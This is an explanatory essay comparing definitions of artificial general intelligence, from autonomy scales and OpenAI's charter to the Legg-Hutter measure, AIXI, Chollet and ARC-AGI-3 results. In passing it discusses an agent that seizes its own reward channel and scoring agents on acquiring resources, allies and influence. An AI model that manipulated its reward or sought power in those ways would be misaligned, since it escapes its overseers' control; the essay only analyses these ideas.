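This scale measures operational autonomy, meaning how a person and a machine divide the work, not whose final goals the work serves. Morris and colleagues keep it separate from capability, so they can call a system AGI before anyone has let it act alone. They can also assess risk more precisely, because a very capable system that only answers questions can go wrong in different ways from an equally capable one that acts unsupervised.

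### OpenAI's charter and the Microsoft contract

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. An assistant that does excellent work but needs new instructions every ten minutes is not autonomous enough to qualify. A system that only equals human workers doesn't qualify either. AlphaFold predicts protein structures better than any human, but it fails the definition because this work is a tiny part of the economy.

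The charter doesn't specify which humans, but it most naturally means the people who do the work now. That is a much higher bar than the median adult, who lacks a surgeon's skills, for example. It is also unclear whether manual work counts. Morris and colleagues suspect that it doesn't, because OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021. They like that the charter focuses on results and that economic value can be measured. But they object that artistic creativity and emotional intelligence may have no clear economic value, and that laws or social attitudes could keep a capable system from doing the work that would show it qualifies as AGI.

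For several years AGI was also a term in a contract. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) traces the clause from 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Because Microsoft's rights would end once AGI was achieved, someone had to be able to tell when that had happened, and the wording of OpenAI's charter was too loose for that. According to a 2024 report in The Information, a 2023 agreement between the companies used profit instead. OpenAI would have achieved AGI when its systems could generate the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

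OpenAI (2025) announced a different procedure that October, under which a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by the company. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first. The announcement didn't define AGI, so the panel would still need a definition to apply, though it may be more trustworthy than a company judging its own product.

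Field (2026) reported in *Microsoft and OpenAI’s famed AGI agreement is dead* that the companies had dropped both the AGI clause and the panel, so there is no longer anything to verify. OpenAI (2026) announced on April 27 that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products runs through 2032 regardless. OpenAI has also moved away from the term more generally. Desmarais (2026) describes the company in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing* as less concerned with AGI than it was almost a decade ago.

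### The case that performance is enough

Morris and colleagues judge systems by what they can do partly because this is much easier to measure than whether a machine thinks. Chen and colleagues, writing in Nature in February 2026, go further. They argue that broad human-level performance is good enough evidence of general intelligence, and that large language models already show it. The argument runs roughly like this:

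1. Individual humans have general intelligence.
2. No human is always right or can do everything, and very few make revolutionary discoveries. General intelligence therefore requires none of these things.
3. We attribute general intelligence to other people because of how they talk, behave and solve problems, without looking inside their heads. The same evidence should count for machines.
4. Language models supply more of this evidence than we normally ask of a person.
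5. So language models have general intelligence too.

Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers, as Johnson describes in an article for the University of California. The Turing-test tier covers basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a 2025 study at the university's San Diego campus, judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they identified the real humans as human. The expert tier includes gold medals in olympiads and PhD-level problems in several fields. Chen and colleagues think that the best models have reached the first two tiers. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, and they don't consider it necessary for general intelligence because so few people would meet it.

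They also answer a series of objections:

| Objection | Answer |
|---|---|
| Models have no internal model of the world | Having one only requires being able to predict what would happen if circumstances were different |
| Models have no body | We would call an alien intelligent if we knew it only by radio, and Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech |
| Models state falsehoods with confidence | So do people, who have false memories and cognitive biases |
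| Models need far more data than children do | A chess master who took ten years to get there plays as well as one who took a single year |
| Models have no goals of their own | The Oracle of Delphi would count as intelligent, though it only answered questions |

Chen and colleagues concede that language models don't form independent goals or start acting unprompted as humans do, and that even coding agents typically wait for a user to give them a task. But they deny that this bears on intelligence. They think autonomy matters for moral responsibility instead, and that people confuse autonomy with intelligence because humans have both.

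Will Conner, the Daily Nous commenter who considers goals necessary for general intelligence, doesn't think this addresses the objection. Showing that intelligence and autonomy are different things doesn't show that you can have one without the other. Fire and oxygen are different things, for example, but a fire goes out without oxygen. The Oracle is meant to be a case of intelligence without autonomy, so it offers more support than the distinction alone. But the case is imaginary, and anyone who thinks general intelligence needs goals will say that the Oracle has plenty of knowledge but no general intelligence. Making progress would require identifying a cognitive task that a system can't do unless it sets its own goals, or giving a reason to think there isn't one.

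### The replies

Daniel Story, another commenter at Daily Nous, accuses Chen and colleagues of changing their definition halfway through. Their definition, doing almost all human cognitive tasks, is itself a comparison with humans. Yet when critics point out that some of those tasks involve moving a body, Chen and colleagues call the requirement anthropocentric. They could reasonably answer that controlling an arm isn't a cognitive task, or that "almost all" leaves room for exceptions, but they would then need to say which tasks count. Morris and colleagues avoid this problem by specifying non-physical tasks from the start.

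Conner objects to the examples of the alien and Hawking for a different reason. He takes the argument for embodiment to be that general intelligence requires adapting to feedback from an environment, which Hawking did all his life. This is a better objection than the one in the table, though it applies more strongly to a chatbot that answers one question than to a software agent that runs its code, reads the error message and tries again.

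The comparison with human error also drew criticism. Elisa Freschi argues that models make completely different kinds of mistakes from people. Another commenter adds that a philosophy professor can tell you roughly where their own answers are likely to be weak, whereas a language model's errors are unpredictable. The professor is using metacognition, one of the ten abilities Burnell and colleagues list. If models lack it, the fact that people also make mistakes isn't a full defence. But you can test for metacognition by asking a system how confident it is and checking how often it is right, so the objection is about how well current models perform and gives no reason to distrust performance as a criterion.

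Freschi also rejects the chess-master analogy, since the gap between the few sentences a child hears and the billions of words a model needs is far greater than the gap between ten years and one. She thinks the easiest explanation is that the child recognises a pattern while the model relies on the quantity of data. Chen and colleagues can still say that the amount of practice doesn't affect the level of skill, but they can't so easily dismiss the possibility that learning from a few examples is itself one of the cognitive tasks humans can do.

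In *AI and the human mind*, a reply published in Nature, Vannacci (2026) disputes the third step, the inference from behaviour. He argues that people and language models aren't comparable black boxes. We don't fully understand how the human mind produces behaviour, so we have no explanation for it that rivals intelligence. We do have one for language models, because we know that they work by statistically optimised prediction of the next piece of text. He thinks that to establish AGI we would need behaviour that this mechanism can't fully explain.

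This standard looks impossible to meet. Everything a machine does presumably results from its mechanism, and the same is true of people. If neuroscientists one day explained every human action in terms of neurons, Vannacci's test would seem to imply that humans had no intelligence. People can also know a mechanism in outline without knowing why it works. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the Nature article, told Johnson that researchers built highly capable systems without understanding why they succeeded. Vannacci's view is more plausible if he only means that knowing how something was made can affect what its behaviour proves. Tim Maudlin makes the same point with his comparison to fake fruit, and both arguments raise the question of whether a system could produce the right output by the wrong process.

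*Turing cycles* (2026), a short blog post, objects to the question of whether AI has human-level intelligence. It describes such intelligence as a "complicated grab bag of abilities", so the answer is yes in one sense and no in another. Chen and colleagues already accept that any exact threshold is arbitrary, and they could add that vague terms still have clear cases, just as people can recognise a bald man without a precise definition of baldness. But language models don't look like a clear case. We are used to judging other people, none of whom had abilities as uneven as GPT-5's.

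### A machine that learns like a child

Human-level performance may not be necessary for general intelligence. In 1950 Alan Turing suggested writing a program that imitates a child's mind, rather than an adult's, and then educating it. Suppose someone does this and it works. On its first day the machine can't read, add or hold a conversation, so it fails every test that an adult would pass. After twenty years of lessons, with no change to its design, it is good at accounting, speaks Welsh and can write passable crime novels.

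A machine that is generally intelligent after years of learning was arguably generally intelligent from the start and merely ignorant. If so, a definition that requires human-level performance would exclude a real AGI for its first years. The roboticist Murray Shanahan's definition, one of the nine that Morris and colleagues review, avoids this by describing AGI as AI that isn't specialised for particular tasks but can learn to perform as broad a range of them as a human. The definition that Burnell and colleagues quote from Goertzel and Pennachin's book doesn't mention human level. It requires the ability to solve a variety of complex problems as well as to learn new ones, so the machine would still fail it at first, but might pass long before it was as capable as an adult human.

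Morris and colleagues agree that a general system must be able to learn new skills, but they also require performance. On their scale, a new machine that hasn't learned anything yet wouldn't reach Level 1, because an unskilled adult can do far more. It would rank below the ChatGPT of 2023 despite having the potential to overtake it at everything. They could fairly reply that potential is easy to claim, since a brilliant learner and a useless program would both score zero on the first day.

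We can tell them apart by teaching each one something and testing it again. This is a performance test of learning, so it again raises the question of how the machine compares with humans. A machine that needed ten thousand years to learn to read would hardly count as AGI, nor would one that learned everything a five-year-old can do and then stopped. The child machine therefore shows that a human standard could apply to how broadly and quickly a system learns instead of to its present skills, but it doesn't show that AGI needs no human standard.

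Chen and colleagues take nearly the opposite approach in the case of the chess master, counting the level of skill regardless of how long it took to acquire. Both approaches are coherent, but they can lead to opposite conclusions about the same system. A model with expert knowledge and no ability to retain anything new would do well on skill and badly on learning, while the child machine would do the reverse. The emphasis on learning seems more plausible as an account of general intelligence, since otherwise the child machine would become generally intelligent just by completing its education. OpenAI can reasonably ignore this objection in its charter, because a machine that has just started its lessons does no economically valuable work.

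## Rational action as a condition

The third condition is rational action. An action is rational if, judging by the information the system has at the time, it serves a given goal better than the other actions the system could have taken. This condition doesn't need a group of humans as the standard, unlike human-level performance, which compares a system's results with people's.

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, illustrate this with a guessing game. Someone repeatedly tosses two coins, and you win a dollar each time you correctly guess the number of heads. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, so guessing one earns 50 cents a round on average, while guessing zero or two earns 25. If each coin instead lands heads with probability *p*, the chance of two heads is *p*² and the chance of one is 2*p*(1 − *p*), so two becomes the better guess once *p* is above 2/3.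 A player who hasn't seen any tosses has no reason to suspect a bias towards heads, so guessing one is rational. It would be irrational to keep guessing one after fifty rounds of mostly double heads.

A rational choice can still turn out badly. In another of their examples, a man lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" He gives you the note if you say yes and pockets it if you say no. By the thirteenth note you have worked out the pattern, but you don't know that he will shoot you if you say yes to that one. Saying yes is still the intelligent choice, although someone not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say no and survive. The condition therefore concerns expected success, averaged over the possibilities the agent can't rule out, rather than actual success.

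### Legg and Hutter's measure

Shane Legg, who suggested the name "artificial general intelligence", and Marcus Hutter wanted a definition that would apply to any machine, however unlike a human. They looked for what experts' definitions of human intelligence had in common and concluded that an agent is intelligent to the extent that it can reach goals in many different kinds of environment. They then turned this into a formula:

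Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | The agent: a rule that takes everything the agent has seen and done so far and gives the probability of each possible next action |
| μ | An environment: a rule that takes the same history and gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward |
| E | The set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1 |
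| V(π, μ) | The total reward that the agent can expect in μ |
| K(μ) | The complexity of μ: the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it |
| 2^(−K(μ)) | The weight of μ, which halves with each extra bit |
| Υ(π) | The agent's score, which Legg and Hutter call its universal intelligence (Υ is a capital upsilon) |

K is called Kolmogorov complexity. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it with a loop, whereas no short program can print a trillion random digits. A program's length depends on the computer it is written for, so K also depends on the reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program that any other computer can. Someone has to choose this machine before measuring complexity.

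Legg and Hutter can't count all environments equally because there are infinitely many of them. They give simple ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that you should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. For example, if a question on an intelligence test is what follows 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. Preferring 10 relies on Occam's razor, because the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 as its first four terms, but its fifth is 58.

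*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this motivation for the formula. Favouring simple hypotheses may be a good way to learn about the world, but it doesn't follow that success in simple worlds should count for more. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that the score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments are more complex than that. Part of this problem is unavoidable. If infinitely many weights have a finite sum, some finite group of environments must carry 99% of the total, so Legg and Hutter can only be criticised for which environments their formula puts in that group.

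The measure does put some simple agents in a sensible order. Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess, which is just one environment with a small weight. A crude program that records which actions have led to rewards, and usually repeats the best one, scores higher because it can exploit simple patterns in almost any environment.

Planning ahead raises the score further. Legg and Hutter describe a playground slide on which an agent gets a small reward for resting at the bottom, nothing for climbing up and a larger reward for sliding down. An agent that considers only its next reward will rest forever, while one that looks two steps ahead will climb and then slide, earning over five times as much in those two steps as it would by resting.

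### AIXI, the ideal agent

AIXI, an agent Hutter introduced in 2000, has the highest possible score. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about which environment it is in, and gives simpler ones higher initial probabilities. After each observation, it uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of the hypotheses that predicted the observation well and lower that of the others. It then evaluates every possible future under every hypothesis and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

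Suppose it takes 2 bits to describe the hypothesis that a coin is fair and 5 bits to describe the hypothesis that it has two heads. AIXI starts by treating the fair coin as 2³ = 8 times as likely. A two-headed coin is twice as likely as a fair one to produce a head, so each head makes up for one extra bit of complexity. After three heads in a row the two hypotheses are equally likely, and after a fourth the two-headed coin is more likely.

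Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity K of every environment. If the rationality condition required acting as well as AIXI, it would exclude every possible computer program, and presumably every human too. The condition must require less than that, but it is hard to say how much less. Legg and Hutter wondered whether a human would score much higher than some machine learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialised for handling information from human senses.

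*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), by a Google DeepMind group that includes Legg and Hutter, treats the score as a continuous scale with AIXI at the top and sets no pass mark. It describes AGI separately, as a system at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks. This approach is enough for the paper's purpose, which only requires AGI and superintelligence to be far apart on the scale, but it doesn't help determine whether a particular system has reached AGI.

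They also warn against comparing AIXI directly with a trained language model. AIXI starts with no experience and learns as it goes, rather like Turing's child machine, so the fair comparison is with the method used to train the model. Alternatively, you could imagine giving AIXI the same training data first. Even then, a more specialised system might beat it on a particular set of benchmarks, because AIXI is guaranteed to win only when the range of tasks is broad enough.

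### How the reference machine can reverse a ranking

Suppose there are only two environments. On the chosen reference machine, the first takes 2 bits to describe and the second takes 5, so their weights are 2⁻² = 0.25 and 2⁻⁵ ≈ 0.031. Agent A expects a reward of 0.9 in the first environment and 0.1 in the second. Agent B expects 0.5 in both. Their scores are:

A: 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.031 × 0.1 ≈ 0.228

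B: 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.031 × 0.5 ≈ 0.141

Now switch to a machine on which the first environment takes 5 bits and the second takes 2.

| | Weight of first environment | Weight of second environment | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original machine | 0.25 | 0.031 | 0.228 | 0.141 |
| New machine | 0.031 | 0.25 | 0.053 | 0.141 |

The agents behave exactly as before, but A now scores well below B instead of well above it. A's lead over B is 0.4 times the difference between the first environment's weight and the second's, so A scores higher whenever the first environment has the shorter description. Which description is shorter doesn't depend on the agents.

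The choice of universal machine can greatly change Legg and Hutter's weights. Any universal machine can run another's programs using a translating program, so switching machines adds at most a fixed number of bits to any description. For many purposes this hardly matters, since a few hundred bits make little difference to the complexity of a very long string. But the weights are powers of two, so a shift of three bits, as in the example, changes a weight by a factor of 8, and a shift of 100 bits could change it by a factor of about 10³⁰.

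Legg and Hutter acknowledged that a new reference machine could change the order of agents, but expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents if the machines were simple. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) show how large the effect can be without that restriction. They describe an environment in which one first action leads to full reward forever and the other leads to none, and construct a weighting that gives this environment 99.9% of the total. Every agent then scores above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending only on its first action. By similar methods, they show that an agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum, and that AIXI can score close to the minimum.

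AIXI's starting probabilities also depend on a reference machine, and a bad choice of machine can ruin its behaviour. Leike and Hutter choose one that makes AIXI almost certain, say 99%, that breaking an arbitrary rule for acting will mean zero reward forever. Breaking the rule then has an expected value of at most about 0.01, so AIXI obeys as long as it expects more reward than that from obeying. Obeying never tests the threat, so AIXI stays just as certain of it. In a task of predicting a string of ones and zeros, AIXI could be stuck with a rule that gets only a third of them right, which is worse than guessing at random.

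*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that extra exploration can alleviate this problem. But Leike and Hutter point out that one such method has the agent take actions it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Researchers have not agreed on how much an ideally rational agent should risk to learn.

One could object that nobody would choose these reference machines. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. One attempt looked for a preferred set using the lengths of the programs that translate between machines, but no stable answer exists. Requiring a short translation to and from some standard machine leaves open which machine should be the standard.

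Legg and Veness (2011) provide some encouraging practical evidence in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. They estimated scores by testing agents on randomly sampled programs from a simple machine. The agents they expected to be more intelligent scored higher, and minor changes to the machine made no qualitative difference. It was the first and only machine they tried, so they are less likely to have found a favorable one by chance, though they admit that it is a single data point.

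A high score can be a sufficient condition for AGI only if the machine is specified, because otherwise a system that does nothing could qualify. If a simple machine is fixed in advance, an extremely high score would be impressive, since the agent would have to do well in most simple environments and many complicated ones. The choice of machine matters more for the close comparisons that people tend to argue about, such as whether a system has just overtaken humans.

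### Wang's objection about resources

AIXI considers every possible future before it acts. The economist Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality doesn't require this, since people with limited time and knowledge can't look infinitely far ahead or relate every problem to every other. The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed a version for machines, which should ideally behave as successfully as the available information and computing power allow.

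Wang (2019), in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, makes the shortage part of the definition. He defines intelligence as the capacity of an information-processing system to adapt to its environment while working with "insufficient knowledge and resources". This requires the system to be:

- finite, so that it has to manage its own memory and processing time
- able to work in real time, with new tasks arriving at any moment and answers losing value if they come late
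- open to tasks with any content, including ones beyond its current skills

Adapting means using past experience to predict what will happen and to decide where to direct limited effort. As with the $10 notes, an adjustment can be adaptive even if the prediction turns out wrong and the adjustment makes things worse.

On this view, a fixed ability is the opposite of intelligence, however impressive the ability is. A program that sorts lists perfectly isn't intelligent, while a robot that learns to cope in unfamiliar kitchens, even clumsily, has some intelligence. Wang uses this to explain why people stop calling a problem an AI problem once a program solves it: the program now has all the knowledge and resources the problem needs, so solving it no longer takes intelligence.

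Legg and Hutter had already considered an earlier statement of Wang's definition and called its mention of limited resources "either superfluous, or wrong". They argue that if every real system has limits, there is no need to mention them. And if someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent just because they had resources to spare. They add that we wouldn't consider a rat with human-level abilities more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller.

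Wang replies in *A General Theory of Intelligence* that systems with and without limits have fundamentally different properties, and that a limited system doesn't necessarily become more like an unlimited one as it gets more resources. He also thinks people don't usually consider checking every possibility an intelligent way to solve a problem.

Wang is right that the formula ignores something important, which is how long an agent takes to act. In Legg and Hutter's framework the agent and environment take turns, and the environment waits for as long as the agent needs. An agent that spends a century on each move therefore gets the same score as one that makes the same moves instantly, even though the slow agent would be useless. This could be fixed by giving the agent a second for each turn and counting silence as a move. The agent's limits would then affect its score without appearing in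 the definition.

Wang also objects, less convincingly, that AIXI's actions can change its rewards but not its environment. The environment's underlying rule, μ, takes the agent's past actions into account, so an agent that burns down its house will go on observing ashes. The agent can't change μ itself, but this is no more restrictive than saying that people can't change the laws of physics.

Wang's definition isn't sufficient for human-level AGI, because it doesn't specify how well a system must adapt. He accepts that animals have some intelligence, and a machine that adapted as well as a mouse would presumably qualify too. His condition would have to be combined with one about performance.

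Wang chose his definition using Carnap's criteria of similarity, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. He admires the exactness and simplicity of Legg and Hutter's definition but thinks it does worse on similarity and fruitfulness. In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Joseph Chen (2026) applied the same criteria to six kinds of definition and favoured a different one, which combines predicting the future accurately with benefiting from the predictions. The criteria alone can't determine which definition is best, because they often conflict and, as Wang says, researchers weigh them subjectively.

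### Chollet on learning new skills

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI benchmarks, measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (Bennett, 2025) reports that Chollet thinks AGI must be able to generalise and acquire skills at least as well as a human. If two programs play an unfamiliar card game equally well, but one needed twenty hands to learn it and the other needed twenty million, the first is far more intelligent by Chollet's standard. A program whose developers had built in the strategy would get little credit, since it hadn't learned anything.

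This is almost the opposite of judging a chess master by skill alone, regardless of how long the skill took to acquire. Legg and Hutter's position is in between. Their score doesn't measure learning separately, but slow learners miss rewards while they learn and so tend to score lower.

Bennett thinks Chollet's definition descends from theirs. Both use Kolmogorov complexity and treat simplicity as a guide to what will generalise, so he thinks Chollet's measure is also highly subjective. *Artificial Open World for Evaluating AGI* (2022) agrees with Chollet that an intelligent agent should adapt to "unknown unknowns across an unknown range of tasks and domains", but prefers a meaning of "adapt" closer to Wang's. The difference affects testing, because measuring how quickly a system learns a new puzzle with plenty of time and memory won't show how it copes when five other tasks arrive before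 it has finished.

### Bennett's artificial scientist

Bennett's own objection is to measuring the intelligence of software by itself. Let *f*₁ be a program, *f*₂ the hardware or body that turns the program into behaviour, and *f*₃ the part of the world that determines whether the behaviour succeeds. Success depends on

*f*₃(*f*₂(*f*₁)),

so changing the body or the surroundings can change the result without changing the program. If you swap the wires to a robot's left and right wheels, for example, a program that used to find the door will now drive into the wall. Bennett calls the idea of a separate software mind "computational dualism", after Descartes's view that the mind acts on the body through the pineal gland. On this analysis, the reference machine problem is one case of a general mistake, since the machine is an interpreter between the program and the world.

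Bennett instead treats the program, body and environment as one system. He considers one system more adaptable than another if it can complete every task the other can, and more. He intends this comparison to cover how much data and energy a system needs as well as what it can eventually do.

The comparison uses no weights, so it can't change with the reference machine. The drawback is that many pairs of systems can't be ranked. If the rewards in the earlier example are certain, one task could be to earn at least 0.6 in the first environment and another to earn at least 0.4 in the second. A can complete only the first task and B only the second, so neither is more adaptable. A human and a current AI model surely can't be ranked either, since each can do things that the other can't.

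Bennett defines AGI as an artificial scientist, a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. If this means the system must complete every task that a scientist can, a machine that lacked a single ability would not qualify, even if it were far better at everything else. With a looser standard, Bennett needs a way to trade abilities off against one another, which was the purpose of the weights.

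Bennett says that an artificial scientist must be able to prioritise, plan and carry out useful experiments, and that this requires autonomy, agency and motives. It must also learn about cause and effect, and balance gaining knowledge against using what it knows. Most of these are capability conditions, but motives are not, and he doesn't argue separately for including them. Science doesn't obviously need them either. A laboratory robot could be told to find a better battery material and then choose its own experiments for years. It would need operational autonomy and many subgoals, but its final goal could still be its owner's.

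Bennett might answer that no such robot is free of motives, because he thinks a body already implies a set of goals and subgoals. A robot with a battery, for instance, has to recharge it. But this sets a low bar for having a motive, since even a robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charging station would meet it.

### Where the reward comes from

Legg and Hutter's agent has one fixed goal, to get as much reward as possible. The environment determines what earns the reward, so the same agent can play chess in one environment and solve puzzles in another. They compare this to training a dog. The dog always wants treats, but a trainer can teach it many different tricks by choosing when to give them. They accept that an agent without any objective could perhaps be intelligent, but think its intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequence.

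They also recognise that rewards don't come from the outside world. When you touch something hot, your own body produces the pain. They say a more accurate model would have three parts: an agent, an environment, and a goal system that interprets the state of the environment and rewards the agent. For simplicity, they make the goal system part of the environment. They don't give the agent control of it, because a perfect agent would then give itself the maximum reward forever, which they liken to taking drugs.

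Goals don't have to take the form of a reward signal. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) discusses versions of AIXI that maximise other utility functions, which assign values to possible outcomes, but the researcher still has to supply the function. Russell's and Simon's accounts don't supply a goal either, though an agent needs one to use limited resources well.

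A tester can't supply a missing goal by finding one that fits the agent's behaviour, because some goal always fits. Even for an agent that walks in circles, there is an environment that rewards walking in circles and punishes anything else. Leike and Hutter use such environments to prove that any agent that does better than another in one environment must do worse than it in some other environment. If acting rationally for some goal were enough, every agent would meet the condition. To test the condition, a tester needs to know, independently of the system's behaviour, what goal the system is supposed to have.

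In practice this is easy when someone has given the system a job, such as fixing a bug, because the goal need not be the system's own. Bennett notes that Legg and Hutter's definition treats intelligence as separable from goals, in line with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal.

A system that isn't motivated by the tester's reward is harder to test. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips will look stupid if it is scored on how many staples it makes, however cleverly it makes paperclips. One proposal is to score agents on goals that are useful for almost any end, such as gaining energy, resources or influence. A paperclip maker and a staple maker would both benefit from building power stations, so a tester could compare them without knowing their ultimate goals. As with Legg and Hutter's measure, the score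 would reflect how well an agent tends to do across many situations, so one piece of bad luck wouldn't count against it.

This proposal still needs weights, since someone must decide how much energy is equivalent to a given amount of influence. The score also depends on the agent's final goal. An impatient agent would invest less in power stations than a patient one, and an agent that wanted to shut itself down as soon as possible would collect almost nothing, even if it found an ingenious way to do it. The Oracle of Delphi, which only answers questions, would score close to zero.

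Gathering useful resources is better as evidence of intelligence than as a definition of it. A machine that skilfully acquired money, allies and computing power in many unfamiliar settings would be showing strong evidence of intelligence. A lack of interest in such things is much weaker evidence against it, since a brilliant mathematician might want only a quiet room and a hard problem. Defining intelligence by resource gathering would wrongly rank that mathematician below a less intelligent person who acquired more.

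## Forming goals as a condition

To judge whether a system acts rationally, a tester has to know what goal it is meant to have, and usually supplies one. The fourth condition requires the system to form goals itself. Forming goals can mean at least four different abilities, as a household cooking robot illustrates.

| Ability | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| Deriving subgoals | Its owner asks for dinner for six, so it decides to buy onions |
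| Inferring a goal from the situation | It finds a table laid for six and a pan of chopped vegetables, and concludes that someone wants dinner cooked |
| Inventing goals in order to learn | With nothing to do all afternoon, it sees how thinly it can slice an onion |
| Revising final goals | It stops caring about anyone's dinner and takes up something else for its own sake |

Of the four, only revising final goals counts as goal autonomy, and it has more to do with motivation than with ability. A tester can look for the other three in a system's behaviour.

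### Two definitions that mention goals

In *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, Rathi (2022) defines AGI as an artificial model that can choose the best action for its goal in any environment and create subgoals. People supply the main goal. Rathi thinks an AGI shouldn't be able to change it, because the point of building one is to have it do what people ask.

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, takes a longer list from Herbert Roitblat. On this list, a general intelligence:

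- reasons
- solves problems
- learns
- uses common sense
- defines and adjusts its own goals
- copes with ambiguous situations
- finds new ways to represent what it knows

Jaeger treats all seven as essential.

A machine that ran a country's hospitals superbly for fifty years, always pursuing the aim its owners gave it, could be AGI under Rathi's definition but not under Jaeger's. Jaeger accepts that a program can pick its own tasks without human intervention, but says that it always does so on somebody's behalf. His condition must therefore concern final goals, which he thinks only living things can set for themselves.

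### Subgoals

Rathi lists subgoals separately because the action that looks best now may turn out worse in the long run. But an agent that really chose the best action would already have accounted for the long run. AIXI, the ideal agent, would climb the playground slide without needing "get to the top" as a goal. The subgoal condition therefore either adds nothing for an ideal agent or wrongly excludes it for not needing subgoals.

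Real machines need intermediate goals. Suppose a job takes 20 steps, with 10 options at each step. There are 10²⁰ possible sequences, far too many to check. If the machine can find three good intermediate goals, it can split the job into four stretches of 5 steps and search each one separately, which takes 4 × 10⁵ = 400,000 checks. But if it chooses a goal that every good route avoids, it will find a bad route or none at all.

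The ability to derive subgoals is plausibly necessary for any buildable AGI that has to plan long jobs. But computers have long had this ability, so a condition that requires nothing more excludes very little.

### Working out the goal of an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar environments on which GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%, tests whether a system can infer a goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes the environments as games in which the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a square. The player isn't told what the keys do or what counts as winning. The designers left out words, numbers and conventions such as green meaning "go", so the player has to rely on basic ideas, such as that objects persist and can block one another.

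Each game has several levels, and a level ends when the player reaches a winning state. The first level is easy enough that pressing keys at random sometimes solves it. Later levels combine things the player should have learned earlier. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept a game only if at least two of the ten finished every level.

The score depends on how many actions the system needs. If a typical successful human takes *h* actions on a level and the system takes *a*, the system scores

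(*h* / *a*)²,

with a cap on the credit for beating the human. Taking twice as many actions as the human earns 25%, and taking ten times as many would earn 1%. To save money, testers stop a run after about five times the human number, so finishing at the last moment earns about 4%. Thinking costs nothing, because only actions count. A player that spends thirty moves pursuing the wrong goal will therefore lose most of the marks for that level even if it eventually finds the right one.

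The best score by a leading model on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to close to 100% by September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two set-ups. In the standard one, the model can carry forward only what it writes in its replies. In the other, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from one turn to the next, and the software condenses long histories.

| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Reasoning kept |
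|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The games, and so the goals to infer, were the same in both columns. At low effort, keeping the reasoning raised Astra's score from 17.5% to 98%. Its failures in the standard set-up were therefore more likely due to trouble retaining what it had worked out than to a basic inability to work out goals. With its reasoning kept, Astra at maximum effort needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels.

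Other models soon reached similar scores. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, all in November 2026. These figures are probably comparable with Astra's higher score, because the same list has GPT-6 at 99.95%.

Some smaller models show that a system can be much better at solving puzzles than at inferring goals. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 89% on ARC-AGI-1, where examples show what to do, but 2.82% on ARC-AGI-3, where the system must infer the goal. ARC-AGI-3 also requires exploring and planning, so trouble with goals can't explain the whole gap. But the gap does suggest that a good score for reasoning about new problems doesn't guarantee that a system can work out its goal.

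### Whether inferring a goal counts as forming one

One of the abilities the ARC Prize Foundation tests is "goal-setting", which it defines as identifying interesting or desirable future states without explicit instructions. It says that the agent has to rely on cues from the environment and its "own intrinsic drive". But the prompt in the official test includes the words "Your goal is to win", so the model doesn't need a drive of its own. OpenAI also notes in *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* that models can't see their score but do see which level they are on, so a model can tell that it has won a level when the number goes up.

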